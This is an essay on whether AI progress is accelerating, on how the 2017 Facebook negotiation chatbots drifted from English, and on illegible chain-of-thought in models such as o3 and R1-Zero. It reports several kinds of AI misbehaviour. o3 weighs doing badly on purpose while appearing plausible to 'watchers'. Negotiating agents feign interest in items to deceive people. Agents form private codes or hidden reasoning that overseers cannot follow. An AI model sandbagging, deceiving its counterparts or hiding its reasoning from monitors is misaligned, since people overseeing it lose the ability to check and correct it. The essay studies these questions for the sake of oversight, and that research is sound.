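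No real technology could follow the last column to the end. The seventh doubling would take less than a month and the twentieth about seven hours, while developers need time to run experiments and train a new model. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the "generation time", the time needed to go once around the feedback loop, rapidly shrinks towards zero. The paper also describes growth that is faster than exponential but always finite, so progress could still be very fast.

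The equation contains no threshold of intelligence. All three curves are smooth and differ only in the value of *r*, which stays constant along each curve. A threshold could come from something the equation leaves out, such as a part of research that only people can do. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go 10 times faster. At 99% it would go 100 times faster, and at 100% people would no longer limit its speed. A modest improvement in AI near the end could therefore speed up research enormously.

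### What might reveal the value of *r*

Nobody can read *r* directly off a chart of test scores, partly because companies have been spending more on computation, which speeds up progress without any help from AI. The units of *A* matter too. With *r* = 1, capability grows exponentially, which appears as a straight line on a logarithmic index. If AECI is roughly logarithmic, the upward bend METR found would fit *r* above 1, provided AI caused the bend. A one-time gain from researchers adopting AI agents would look much the same at first.

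A more direct approach is to test how good AI is at research. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave eight open-ended AI research problems to models and to 24 human experts. Each model chose the experiments and interpreted the results, but the same AI programmer ran the experiments for every model, so coding skill didn't affect the comparison. Sherburn measured research "taste" by how much computation each researcher needed to reach a given score, so one who needs half as much as the expert has twice the taste.

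Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each problem, though the confidence interval is 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. These results are good evidence that better AI can speed up one part of AI research, as a positive *r* requires.

But the models' final scores in the TasteVal runs show no change of pace, doubling every 14.6 months. One possible reason is that each additional unit of computation adds less to the score. If doubling the computation adds only one point, a three-point gain is equivalent to an eightfold increase in computation. The efficiency figure is the relevant one for a laboratory short of computer chips, but the final scores are a reason not to assume that the discoveries themselves are arriving four or five times as fast.

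OpenAI's evidence comes from everyday work. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. It added that overall progress would probably be slower than its figures for coding and experiments suggested, because research has many other potential bottlenecks. A second report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), followed in November. According to a summary of its results in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents finished without help rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%.

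Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI says people are still central to AI development. These results are consistent with AI taking over much of the work while people are still needed for the rest. They also show the human share shrinking quickly, at least for tasks that take up to a day.

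### Will there be an intelligence explosion?

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely moved. In November, after METR's report came out, Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, in which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The term means roughly an AI so good that a company would rather use it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

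Their best evidence is METR's judgement that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic. METR was also confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration. From the 80% estimate, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance by November. Several simpler methods, such as extending the trend in research taste, point to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Mowshowitz (2026) emphasises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found no bottleneck that would clearly stop the acceleration. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence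 within a year.

Much of this depends on one report about one company. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, and Salvaggio points out that the report appeared shortly before the company's shares went on sale. The estimates mainly concern tasks with clear answers, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that they range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests. The forecasters admit that their model was wrong and that they don't yet know why. Their earlier work erred in the other direction. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that progress had run at about 65% of the speed in their 2025 scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%.

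Ramez Naam, a technology writer and novelist, thinks the feedback is much too weak for an explosion. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, published in September, Naam (2026) calculates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. This roughly means that *r* in the equation is below 1 and that companies have kept up the pace by spending exponentially more. Naam relies partly on OpenAI's own data, which show agents handling only short pieces of the research process. In *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) describes supporting work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. They found that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it has cost more than the last, which suggests that ideas are getting harder to find.

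In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert makes a related argument about friction. He expects progress to look closer to a straight line than an exponential, because as a company adds more agents and computation, more of their work is repeated or wasted. Smith reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagrees. Patel compares AI research with mathematics, where models went from unreliable addition to solving famous problems in about three years, and argues that AI research also lets models check answers and practise thousands of times.

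METR's report weakens Naam's argument that there was no sign of acceleration. It does less to weaken his argument about diminishing returns, because a doubling in speed over one year can't show whether another doubling will follow. The next year should help settle this. If progress reaches four times its old speed without faster growth in computation, Naam's estimate of the loop will be hard to defend. If it stays near twice the old speed, the acceleration may have come mostly from tools that companies could adopt only once. Naam concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

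### Fast progress and communication

Neither the scores nor the forecasts measure whether people can understand the systems. ARC-AGI-3 scores a model's moves in a game, so explaining those moves clearly would not change its score. The growth equation has no term for language, so all three of its curves are compatible with machines that explain themselves well or badly. In TasteVal, a model has to describe its experiments well enough for another AI to carry them out, so greater capability there goes together with at least one kind of communication.

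Speed leaves people less time to check what a system has done, but this would be true even if every model wrote perfect English.

In ARC-AGI-3's standard setup, a model loses its private reasoning between moves, so it has to write notes for later use. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra wrote these notes in a compact notation it made up for each game, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". Anyone looking at the game can work out that the numbers refer to coloured parts of a machine. With the adapted setup, which produced the near-perfect scores, Astra could rely on stored reasoning. ARC Prize could not see that reasoning because of how the company's software handled it, regardless of what language it was in.

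## Facebook's negotiating chatbots of 2017

GPT-6 Astra, a very capable system, departed from ordinary English in its compact game notes, but the most famous case of this involves much weaker systems. In 2017, researchers at Facebook trained chatbots to bargain with each other, and in some experiments the chatbots' English broke down. News reports then said that the chatbots had invented a secret language and that engineers had panicked and switched them off. Eric Schmidt later advised unplugging agents that invent a language, which is roughly what those reports said Facebook had done.

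### Dividing books, hats and balls

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) had two negotiators divide a set of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each negotiator had a private list of what the items were worth, adding up to 10 points, and the lists overlapped enough that the two couldn't both get everything they wanted. Once one side declared a deal, each separately recorded what it thought they had agreed. Both scored zero if the records differed or if they gave up, which they could do after ten turns.

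The researchers paid people online to play this game and collected 5,808 dialogues. They trained a small neural network to imitate the dialogues, and it wrote fluent English but compromised too readily. They then improved it with reinforcement learning and planning. During reinforcement learning, the network practised against another agent, and the training procedure rewarded good deals. To plan each turn, the network drafted ten possible messages, simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sent the message with the best average result.

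During the practice games, only one agent learned. The researchers kept the other fixed as an imitator of people because "updating the parameters of both agents led to divergence from human language". After every four reinforcement updates, they also gave the learning agent one supervised update, which trained it further to imitate the human dialogues.

| Agent | Score against the imitator | Deals with the imitator | Score against people | Deals with people |
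|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 5.4 to 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
| With reinforcement learning | 7.1 to 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
| With planning | 7.3 to 5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% |
| With both | 8.3 to 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

The agent with both improvements beat the imitator easily and nearly always reached a deal with it, but it reached a deal with people only 57.2% of the time. Two people negotiating with each other reached a deal 80.1% of the time.

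Lewis and colleagues attribute this gap mostly to hard bargaining, rather than to strange English. Few of the people seemed to realise they were talking to a machine, and the overwhelming majority of the new sentences the researchers checked were fluent. Conversations with the strongest agent lasted 7.2 turns on average, compared with 5.3 for the imitator. The agent tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, which worked on a simulated partner, but people often chose to score zero rather than give in.

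Language did play a small part. The strongest agent often opened a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which annoyed people. In the human dialogues, such words usually came at the end, so a simulated partner rarely kept negotiating after receiving them. The agent came to use "Deal" when there was no deal, but its messages still contained only English words.

### From a transcript to a "shutdown"

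Facebook announced the work on 14 June 2017 in a post that said that when both agents learned, they had "developed their own language for negotiating". That phrase was more dramatic than anything in the paper. Within two days, Poetry Foundation's *Machines Develop Non-Human Language* (2017) quoted an Atlantic article by Adrienne LaFrance, who had noticed the remark and called it a glimpse of "the future of language".

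LaFrance published a sample on 20 June, which Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* (2017) reproduces. One agent, Bob, writes "i can i i everything else", and the other, Alice, answers "balls have zero to me to me to me", repeating "to me" several more times. A Facebook spokesperson told LaFrance that conversations like this sometimes still ended in a deal. The linguist at Language Log was willing to call the system a language in the loose sense of "machine language", but doubted that it had the phrase and sentence structure of a human language.

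Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, compared the repetition to saying "the" five times to ask for five copies of something. This can't explain all of the repetition, because Alice's first message repeats "to me" eight times and the negotiations in the paper never involved more than seven items.

On 14 July, the design website Co.Design ran a longer article. According to Slashdot's *Facebook's AI Keeps Inventing Languages That Humans Can't Understand*, it quoted Batra's explanation that "there was no reward to sticking to English language" but also included the line "Then they stopped it". The next day, Elon Musk called AI an existential risk, and he was soon arguing publicly about it with Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. *How The Story Of Facebook "Shutting" Its AI* (Sneha, 2017) traces how the chatbot story then spread. On 29 July, the website Inquisitr combined the Bob and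 Alice transcript with a comparison to Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. Tech Times drew on Inquisitr, the news agency IANS cited Tech Times, and much of the Indian press used IANS. *No, Facebook Did Not Panic and Shut Down an AI Program* (McKay, 2017) quotes a headline from the same days that began "Facebook engineers panic, pull plug on AI".

"There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down," Mike Lewis told Snopes. Lewis said the team wanted bots that could talk to people, so it stopped the experiments in which the bots used English oddly and rewarded them for using it correctly. According to Business Standard's *Media coverage of Facebook AI malfunction irresponsible* (2017), Batra said that changing an experiment's settings is not "shutting down AI". Researchers had stopped something, as the news stories said, but the stories gave the wrong reason and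 the wrong timing. The June announcement already described the fixed partner and the extra training in English, so the researchers had dealt with the problem weeks before the reported emergency.

### How language drift works

The agents' English broke down through language drift, which can happen as follows:

1. Both agents begin as imitators of people. They choose words partly by chance, so now and then one of them writes an odd phrase.
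2. If the conversation ends in a good deal, the training procedure makes all of the agent's words more likely, including the odd ones, because it can't tell which words helped.
3. The other agent is learning from the same conversations, so it gets better at responding to the odd phrase.
4. The phrase now leads to good deals more often, and training strengthens it again.
5. After thousands of conversations, the agents share many usages that nobody else has learned.

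Facebook's experiment shows why the second step is so indiscriminate. Each word's reward was roughly the final score minus the recent average, reduced by 5% for every token between that word and the end of the conversation. If the average was 5 and a deal earned 8, the last word got a reward of 3 and a word twenty tokens earlier got about 1.1, regardless of what the words were.

Keeping one agent fixed breaks the loop at the third step, because that agent never learns the new usage. The extra imitation training works against the second step. Neither measure can stop an agent from exploiting the fixed partner's existing behavior, as with "Deal".

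### Measuring drift and preventing it

Nobody can say exactly what Bob and Alice should have written, so their drift is hard to measure. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, avoided this problem with a translation game. One agent translates a French sentence into English, and a second translates that English into German. The agents are rewarded only for the German, but the researchers can compare both translations with human ones using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the wording matches.

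| Training | English score | German score |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only the second agent learns | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both learn | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both learn, with a reward for likely English | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| The same, with a further reward for matching a picture | 23.65 | 27.87 |

When both agents learned freely, the English score fell by more than half while the German score improved. One pair of agents came to use "punk" in 15 of the 35 sentences where a human translator had written "child". Some of the drift was useless repetition. The first agent had no reason to end a message, so it tended to repeat the same token until the researchers capped the length. Alice's repeated "to me" may have a similar explanation.

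Press reports described the bots' private language as more efficient than English, but this experiment gives little support for that. About three quarters of the improvement in German came when only the second agent learned, so the English couldn't drift. The agents did best when the researchers penalised drift.

A separate language model provided the reward for likely English by scoring how probable each message was. This reward keeps messages grammatical but doesn't ensure that they have the right meaning, so a fluent sentence about democracy could come to stand for two elephants and a lion. Lee and colleagues therefore added another reward, from a model that checks whether a message fits a photograph of the scene. With both rewards, they found no more cases like "punk".

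AI agents can share a private convention even when their wording is readable and accurate. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020), a speaker described one of two pictures so that a listener could pick it out. Agents that invented a code from scratch succeeded 98% of the time with each other on difficult pairs, while people reading the code did no better than chance. When the speaker could only choose among captions written by people, agents that learned together still succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 88% for human listeners. In one case the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures, and the listener still picked the right one.

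The remedy that worked best with people was to keep the speaker's English unchanged. Lazaridou and colleagues froze a network that wrote captions and trained only a second part, which chose among 20 of the network's captions. People then picked the right picture 86% of the time, compared with 78% for ordinary captions and 62% when the reward could change the captioning network itself. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original wording raised that 62% to only 69%.

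Facebook's remedy, mixing in human examples, has a weakness over long training. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, tried a close equivalent in the translation game. The agents' English stayed intelligible at first, then collapsed suddenly after about 150,000 training steps, when the human examples and the reward for German began to push the network in opposite directions. Giving the human examples more weight only delayed the collapse. The agents' German still ended up about as good as that of agents that had kept their English.

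Lu and colleagues also tested repeated re-teaching, in which a copy of the agent practises the task and then writes examples for the original to imitate. The idea is that a learner picks up regular patterns more easily than quirks, so the quirks tend to get lost. Re-teaching avoided the collapse but left the agent worse at predicting how people write. Combining it with human examples gave the best English.

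Less encouragingly, Sullivan and Koller (2026) proved in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that training on outcomes alone puts no upper limit on drift, while training on fixed examples does. They also proved that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model could reach. Penalties for drift could still improve results in the translation game because this second proof is about the best possible model, and those agents were nowhere near it.

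The theorem also measures drift very broadly, counting changes in the answer as well as the wording. Suppose people answer a question correctly 60% of the time, and a model writes exactly as they do but is right 99% of the time. By this measure, its drift is about 1.2. At 99.99% the drift is about 3.0, and it grows without limit as the model's accuracy approaches 100%, even though its English stays the same. The proof therefore doesn't show that better reasoning has to become unreadable. Finding out whether it does in practice takes experiments, including those on the written reasoning of o3 and R1-Zero.

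### Codes between agents since 2017

In a 2025 demonstration called Gibberlink, two AI agents on a phone call recognised each other as machines and switched from speech to bursts of sound. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites it as a case of agents leaving "the human codebook" to send information faster, in a form bystanders can't follow. But the developers had given the agents an existing method of sending data as sound and told them when to use it, so anyone with the right software could decode the call.

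Chatbots can also produce something that looks similar by imitating their training data. In early 2026, agents on Moltbook, a social network for bots, posted about wanting private channels away from people. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, points out that these models were no longer in training, so rewards on the site couldn't have taught them a code. Their training data included plenty of science fiction and probably the coverage of Bob and Alice. Someone who investigated three widely shared screenshots of such posts found that two were linked to accounts marketing messaging apps and the third showed a post that didn't exist.

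The simulated towns run by Emergence are a better candidate for new usage that nobody designed. Fernández de Lis (2026), in *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out*, reports that up to half of the messages in some of these worlds were indecipherable. The headline repeats the mistake of 2017 by claiming that the agents meant to exclude people, since a phrase can spread because it is useful to the agents, whether or not it confuses people. One of the most popular phrases, "The ledger remembers", appeared more than 5,000 times, according to SmarterArticles, and meant that others would consult the record of an agent's actions.

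Developers could also check that agents use terms with the same meaning. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) tests agents on shared events and lets them rely only on terms they apply in the same way. This method cut disagreement between trained language models by 51%. It would help agents understand each other, but people would still need to learn what the terms mean.

### Incomprehension, with no threshold

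Bob and Alice are a case of incomprehension. They kept sending messages, which sometimes led to deals, but people couldn't reliably follow them. "Inability" describes them poorly, because the same kind of network wrote good English when its training rewarded it. The agents that negotiated with people came closer to mismatch, because some used plain English to feign interest in an item worth nothing to them so that they could "concede" it later.

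Whether the chatbots kept to English depended on whether both agents were learning and whether anything rewarded English, not on a threshold of intelligence. The networks were tiny by current standards and could do little except haggle over three kinds of object, and the strongest negotiator in the paper was one that had kept its English. Sullivan and Koller's experiments with small language models suggest the same. Reinforcement learning on school mathematics made the reasoning of two models harder to follow than training on worked examples did, but had almost no such effect on the third, which was the best of the three at mathematics before training.

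## OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1-Zero: written reasoning that drifts from ordinary language

Facebook's chatbots had to make sense to a partner, but a reasoning model writes its chain of thought only for itself. In 2025, two reasoning models became known for chains of thought that drifted from ordinary language. OpenAI's o3 filled parts of its reasoning with English words that made no sense in context, and R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, mixed English with Chinese. Both still gave final answers that people could read.

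### What the drift looks like

Some of o3's odd wording is easy enough to follow. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) quotes a passage in which o3 considers doing badly on purpose while still trying to "appear plausible to watchers". "Watchers" seems to mean anyone who might check the work.

Other passages are much harder to understand. In one, o3 wrote "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade". In others, it repeated words such as "disclaim" and "vantage" more than ten times. The same few words turn up in reasoning about unrelated subjects, including organic chemistry. After one of these loops, o3 wrote "Ok I'm going insane" and "Let's step back", then settled the question it was working on in fairly plain English. It could clearly still write normally. Users saw none of this, because OpenAI shows them the answer and at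 most a summary of the reasoning.

R1-Zero's drift was milder than o3's. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on R1-Zero and its successor R1, reports poor readability and occasional mixing of English and Chinese in one chain of thought. Somebody who knows both languages can follow a switch between them, but can't follow o3's "illusions illusions marinade". R1-Zero put its answer in a separate, marked space, often as a single number that a program could check.

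### How common the strange words are

1a3orn at first suspected that the quoted examples came from only the strangest thousandth of o3's reasoning, but withdrew this after seeing the published word counts. In some tests "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often as in ordinary web text. The odd words were more common when o3 answered graduate-level science questions than when researchers tested whether it would scheme. "Redwood", probably from the name of the safety organisation Redwood Research, appeared as often as once every 2,900 tokens in alignment tests.

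For some later models, Apollo Research measured the share of reasoning tokens in a non-Latin script. OpenAI published the results in its system card, or safety report, for GPT-5.3-Codex.

| Model | Share in non-Latin script | Roughly one token in |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.016% | 6,250 |
| GPT-5.2 Robin Alpha | 0.012% | 8,300 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.55% | 180 |

The share fell slightly and then rose about 46-fold, rather than climbing steadily as models improved. Apollo found that the foreign words often made sense as replacements for English ones and were more frequent when the reasoning had degenerated into loops. This measure can't detect o3's kind of drift, because "marinade" and "disclaim" are English words in Latin letters.

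### DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language

DeepSeek wanted to find out whether a model could learn to reason without human examples, so it skipped the usual stage of imitating worked solutions and trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. On AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, the model's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

For each problem, R1-Zero wrote 16 attempts. The training procedure gave each attempt a reward *r*, then compared it with the others:

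*A* = (*r* − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

The procedure made every token in an attempt more likely if *A* was positive and less likely if *A* was negative. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns nothing, and four of the 16 attempts are correct. (The example leaves out a reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places.) Each correct attempt gets an *A* of about 1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. A correct attempt that is half in Chinese gets the same 1.7 as one entirely in English.

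The procedure also penalised R1-Zero slightly for departing from an earlier copy of itself. But DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest version every 400 steps, about 25 times in all, so the penalty could slow a change in wording but didn't tie the model to the language it started with.

Some changes did not make the text harder to read. At one point in training, R1-Zero suddenly began using "wait" much more often when reconsidering, as a person might. Its scores also jumped after about 8,200 training steps because DeepSeek had just doubled the maximum length of an attempt.

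To make R1 more readable, DeepSeek first trained it on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style. During reinforcement learning, it then added a second reward:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

A chain of 1,000 words with 950 in English scores 0.95. With 1 point for a correct answer, a correct attempt entirely in English now earns 2, a correct one that is half in Chinese earns 1.5, and a wrong one entirely in English earns 1. Correctness still matters more, but among correct attempts, those with more English now earn more. The effect is surprisingly large on easy problems. When all 16 attempts are correct, the old rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the problem. With the language reward, the attempts differ only in their share of English, and dividing by the standard deviation turns even a small difference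 into a strong signal.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that the reward slightly reduced performance. DeepSeek tested it separately on a model with 7 billion parameters, whose language became steadily less consistent without the reward. With it, the model did about as well at mathematics and slightly worse at coding. DeepSeek accepted the lower performance because people prefer readable reasoning.

This small loss doesn't show that mixed language is better for thinking. Training for any second goal can reduce performance on the first, and the reward penalises a useful bilingual habit copied from people just as much as a private code. The supplement to the Nature version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), suggests that R1-Zero mixed languages because most of its original training text was in Chinese and English.

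The remedy also addresses only drift into other languages. A chain of thought consisting of "vantage illusions parted" would still get the highest possible language score, because all three words are English.

### Is drift the normal result of this training?

The main dispute is over whether reinforcement learning on outcomes normally makes a model's wording drift, or whether OpenAI made an unusual mistake with o3. Neither side thinks that o3 invented a whole new language.

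Bronson Schoen, who has studied o3's reasoning at Apollo Research, thinks this training produces drift unless something prevents it. R1-Zero is a good example, because DeepSeek trained it without rewarding wording and then had to deal with the resulting drift. In the discussion below 1a3orn's typology, Schoen also quotes Meta's report on a coding model. Meta found that gibberish usually lowers rewards and declines early in training, but "can increase later" when some attempts containing it succeed.

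Schoen's best evidence about o3 itself comes from a few chains of thought the model wrote after its main reinforcement learning but before its safety training. Loops of "disclaim" and "illusions" were much rarer at that stage, but words such as "Redwood" were already common and the vocabulary had drifted noticeably. The safety training, in which the model learned from examples of reasoning, seems to have added most of the loops, which Schoen hadn't expected. This suggests that outcome rewards caused the milder drift and that the safety training, though meant to improve the model, made its reasoning far less readable.

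1a3orn and nostalgebraist, another pseudonymous writer on language models, think o3 is the exception. Both have read a great deal of reasoning from other companies' models, and nostalgebraist reports finding nothing as strange as o3's. Several of those models are more capable than o3, and some probably received more reinforcement learning, so they should also show severe drift if such training normally caused it. GPT-5 did use some of the words o3 overused, but 1a3orn suspects that OpenAI trained its later models partly on o3's reasoning. If so, those models don't count as separate examples of drift.

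1a3orn also looked for signs of a more efficient language in DeepSeek's V3.2, whose training penalised long reasoning. The model shortened "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs", but this used more tokens, because "Dog" and "Fish" are one token each and "Dg" and "Fs" are two each. One abbreviated passage took 92 tokens, compared with 89 for the same passage in full words. The model also sometimes wrote a wrong Chinese character that sounds the same as the right one, a common mistake among people who type Chinese by pronunciation. Language models don't use keyboards, so V3.2 had probably learned the mistake from people's hurried notes, and perhaps the abbreviations as well.

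Schoen replies that other companies may have trained their models to write readable reasoning. Anthropic, for example, used to reward its models' reasoning directly. It stopped with Claude 4.5, but it still trained the new models on reasoning from the old ones and accidentally exposed some later reasoning to the system that assigns rewards. nostalgebraist answers that recent Claude models are no less readable than earlier ones, so a readable starting point may be enough to keep a model readable. nostalgebraist also objects that Schoen's view is hard to test if every unreadable model supports it and every readable one might have had undisclosed training that kept it readable. Schoen similarly objects that explaining each unreadable model as a separate mistake wouldn't have predicted the foreign words in GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning.

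Better measurements of illegible reasoning would help, but the best-known attempt had problems. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) compared 14 models and reported that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often wrote nonsense before returning to perfectly coherent answers. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (nostalgebraist, April 2026) repeated the R1 test with the same code but a different company running the model. The test used 100 difficult science questions, with three attempts at each, and another AI model scored how illegible the reasoning was.

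| R1 test | Average illegibility | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jose's data | 4.3 | 36.6% | 40.3% |
| nostalgebraist's rerun | 2.3 | 40.5% | 28.8% |

No chain in the rerun scored above 5, whereas Jose had reported that 29.4% scored above 7. On the questions that had produced the worst gibberish, the share of wrong answers fell from 78% to 48%. Jose accepted that a faulty set-up had contaminated the original results. Much of R1's apparent drift therefore came from the way one company ran the finished model rather than from its training. The rerun didn't cover R1-Zero or QwQ, so Jose's figures for those models remain uncertain.

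Schoen is probably right that training on outcomes can make a model's language drift, since R1-Zero and the early o3 samples are both evidence for it. But the severity of o3's drift looks more like an accident. Sullivan and Koller's mixed results with small models are consistent with this. None of these cases suggests that drift begins at a particular level of intelligence, and models more capable than o3 have written more plainly.

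A controlled experiment could settle much of the dispute. Researchers would copy one model several times and train only some of the copies on clear examples of reasoning before reinforcement learning. They would then reward all the copies only for correct answers, for as long as a leading company would, and publish random samples of the reasoning from each stage. If even the copies trained on clear examples drifted further and further, Schoen would be right that drift is the default. If those copies stayed readable, the starting text would matter more than the reward. The researchers would have to repeat this with models from several companies, because one model might not be typical.

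A separate test, removing the strange words from a model's reasoning, could show whether they do anything. 1a3orn lists six possible causes of strange reasoning, which predict different results from this test. Performance should fall a great deal if the words belong to a more efficient language, but little or not at all if they are useless habits that happened to accompany successful attempts. A third possibility is that filler helps the model break out of a repetitive line of thought. Small drops would be hard to interpret, though. Jose points out that deleting the words leaves the model working from text unlike anything it would normally write, which might lower its performance even if the words were useless.

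### Can weaker models use a stronger model's reasoning?

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, measured legibility by testing whether a weaker reader could use the reasoning, rather than by asking how readable it seemed. They collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 models with downloadable weights. Each model had answered the same 7,033 questions from mathematics competitions, graduate-level science and law school admissions tests.

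The researchers took chains that led to correct answers and gave two much smaller models the opening part of each. These models had to continue from there and answer the question. The researchers repeated this with longer and longer openings and averaged the smaller models' accuracy over all the lengths. For example, if a small model answers 20% of questions correctly after seeing a quarter of the reasoning, 40% after half, 60% after three quarters and 100% after all of it, the average is 55%. A chain that explained more at the beginning would score higher.

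| Model | Its own accuracy | Rank for helping weaker models (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 |

The most accurate model was nearly the least helpful. Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and helpfulness, and conclude that current training tends to produce reasoning that works for strong models but that weak models learn little from. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 are important exceptions because both were among the most accurate and the most helpful models.

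The negative relationship also depends heavily on OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models. Ranking all 12 models by their overall results gives a correlation of only about −0.2, and leaving those two out changes it to about 0.3. Twelve models are too few to establish a trend in either direction, but these results give no good reason to think that more capable models are generally harder to follow. They fit rather better with nostalgebraist's view that OpenAI's models are unusual.

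GPT-OSS-120B's low rank may have little to do with strange wording. Its reasoning is short and rarely repeats itself, and longer chains of reasoning generally helped the weaker models more. Readers can get lost when reasoning skips steps, even if every word is ordinary English.

Roytburg and colleagues also asked small models to judge whether pieces of reasoning were correct. In mathematics, the small models did better with reasoning from models that ranked high for helpfulness. In science, this advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for the length of the reasoning, probably because the small models didn't know enough chemistry or biology to recognise a false statement. The researchers didn't test human readers, who might struggle in different places. They also left out closed models such as GPT-5, because the companies provide only summaries of their reasoning.

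### Readable text and the actual computation

All these tests measure whether the text is legible, not whether it is faithful to the model's computation. A chain that switches between Chinese and English could accurately record that computation, and one in neat English could have little to do with it.

Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes several experiments that cast doubt on faithfulness. In 2024, researchers at New York University showed that strings of dots could replace a readable chain of thought. This works because a network performs another round of computation for every token it writes, whatever the token is. In 2025, researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, found that between 30% and 60% of the steps in some models' mathematical reasoning had minimal effect on the answer. Removing half of the steps barely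 hurt performance.

The laboratory of Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, replaced a model's correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant reasoning, and the model did no worse on a formal task. Even when the researchers trained a model only on correct reasoning, it sometimes wrote an invalid argument and then gave the right solution.

These findings show that reasoning text can be useful without meaning what it appears to mean, but not that this is always the case. A step that checks an earlier result and finds no mistake can be a real check even if deleting it changes nothing. And if 30–60% of the steps had little effect, the remaining steps had more effect.

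Kambhampati calls the text "mumblings". He thinks a model comes up with answers by a process somewhere between pattern matching and reasoning, and that the words help much as muttering to yourself can help you remember something. Related words may work better than unrelated ones, but they needn't form a valid argument. On this view, even a tidy paragraph isn't a record of thought, so o3's "marinade" is less mysterious.

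Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, takes almost the opposite view. In May 2026, one of the company's models solved the unit distance problem, a famous open problem in geometry, and Bubeck says the model was "reasoning like a human would". He told Quanta Magazine that people could read its chain of thought for themselves. He also dismisses some earlier criticism of AI reasoning as being about a quirk of now-obsolete models.

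Bubeck has a point about the older experiments, many of which used small models that could never have found such a proof. But OpenAI published a summary of the chain of thought, which two experts had rewritten with the help of another AI model. The summary can show that the argument is sound and that people can follow it. To find out whether the model relied on that argument, researchers would have to alter steps in the original chain of thought.

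The two men could each be right about different models, or about different parts of the same chain of thought. A model may need to write out its intermediate results for a long calculation but not for an easy one. The experiment with dots is an extreme case, since a reader who understands every token still learns nothing about how the network reached its answer.

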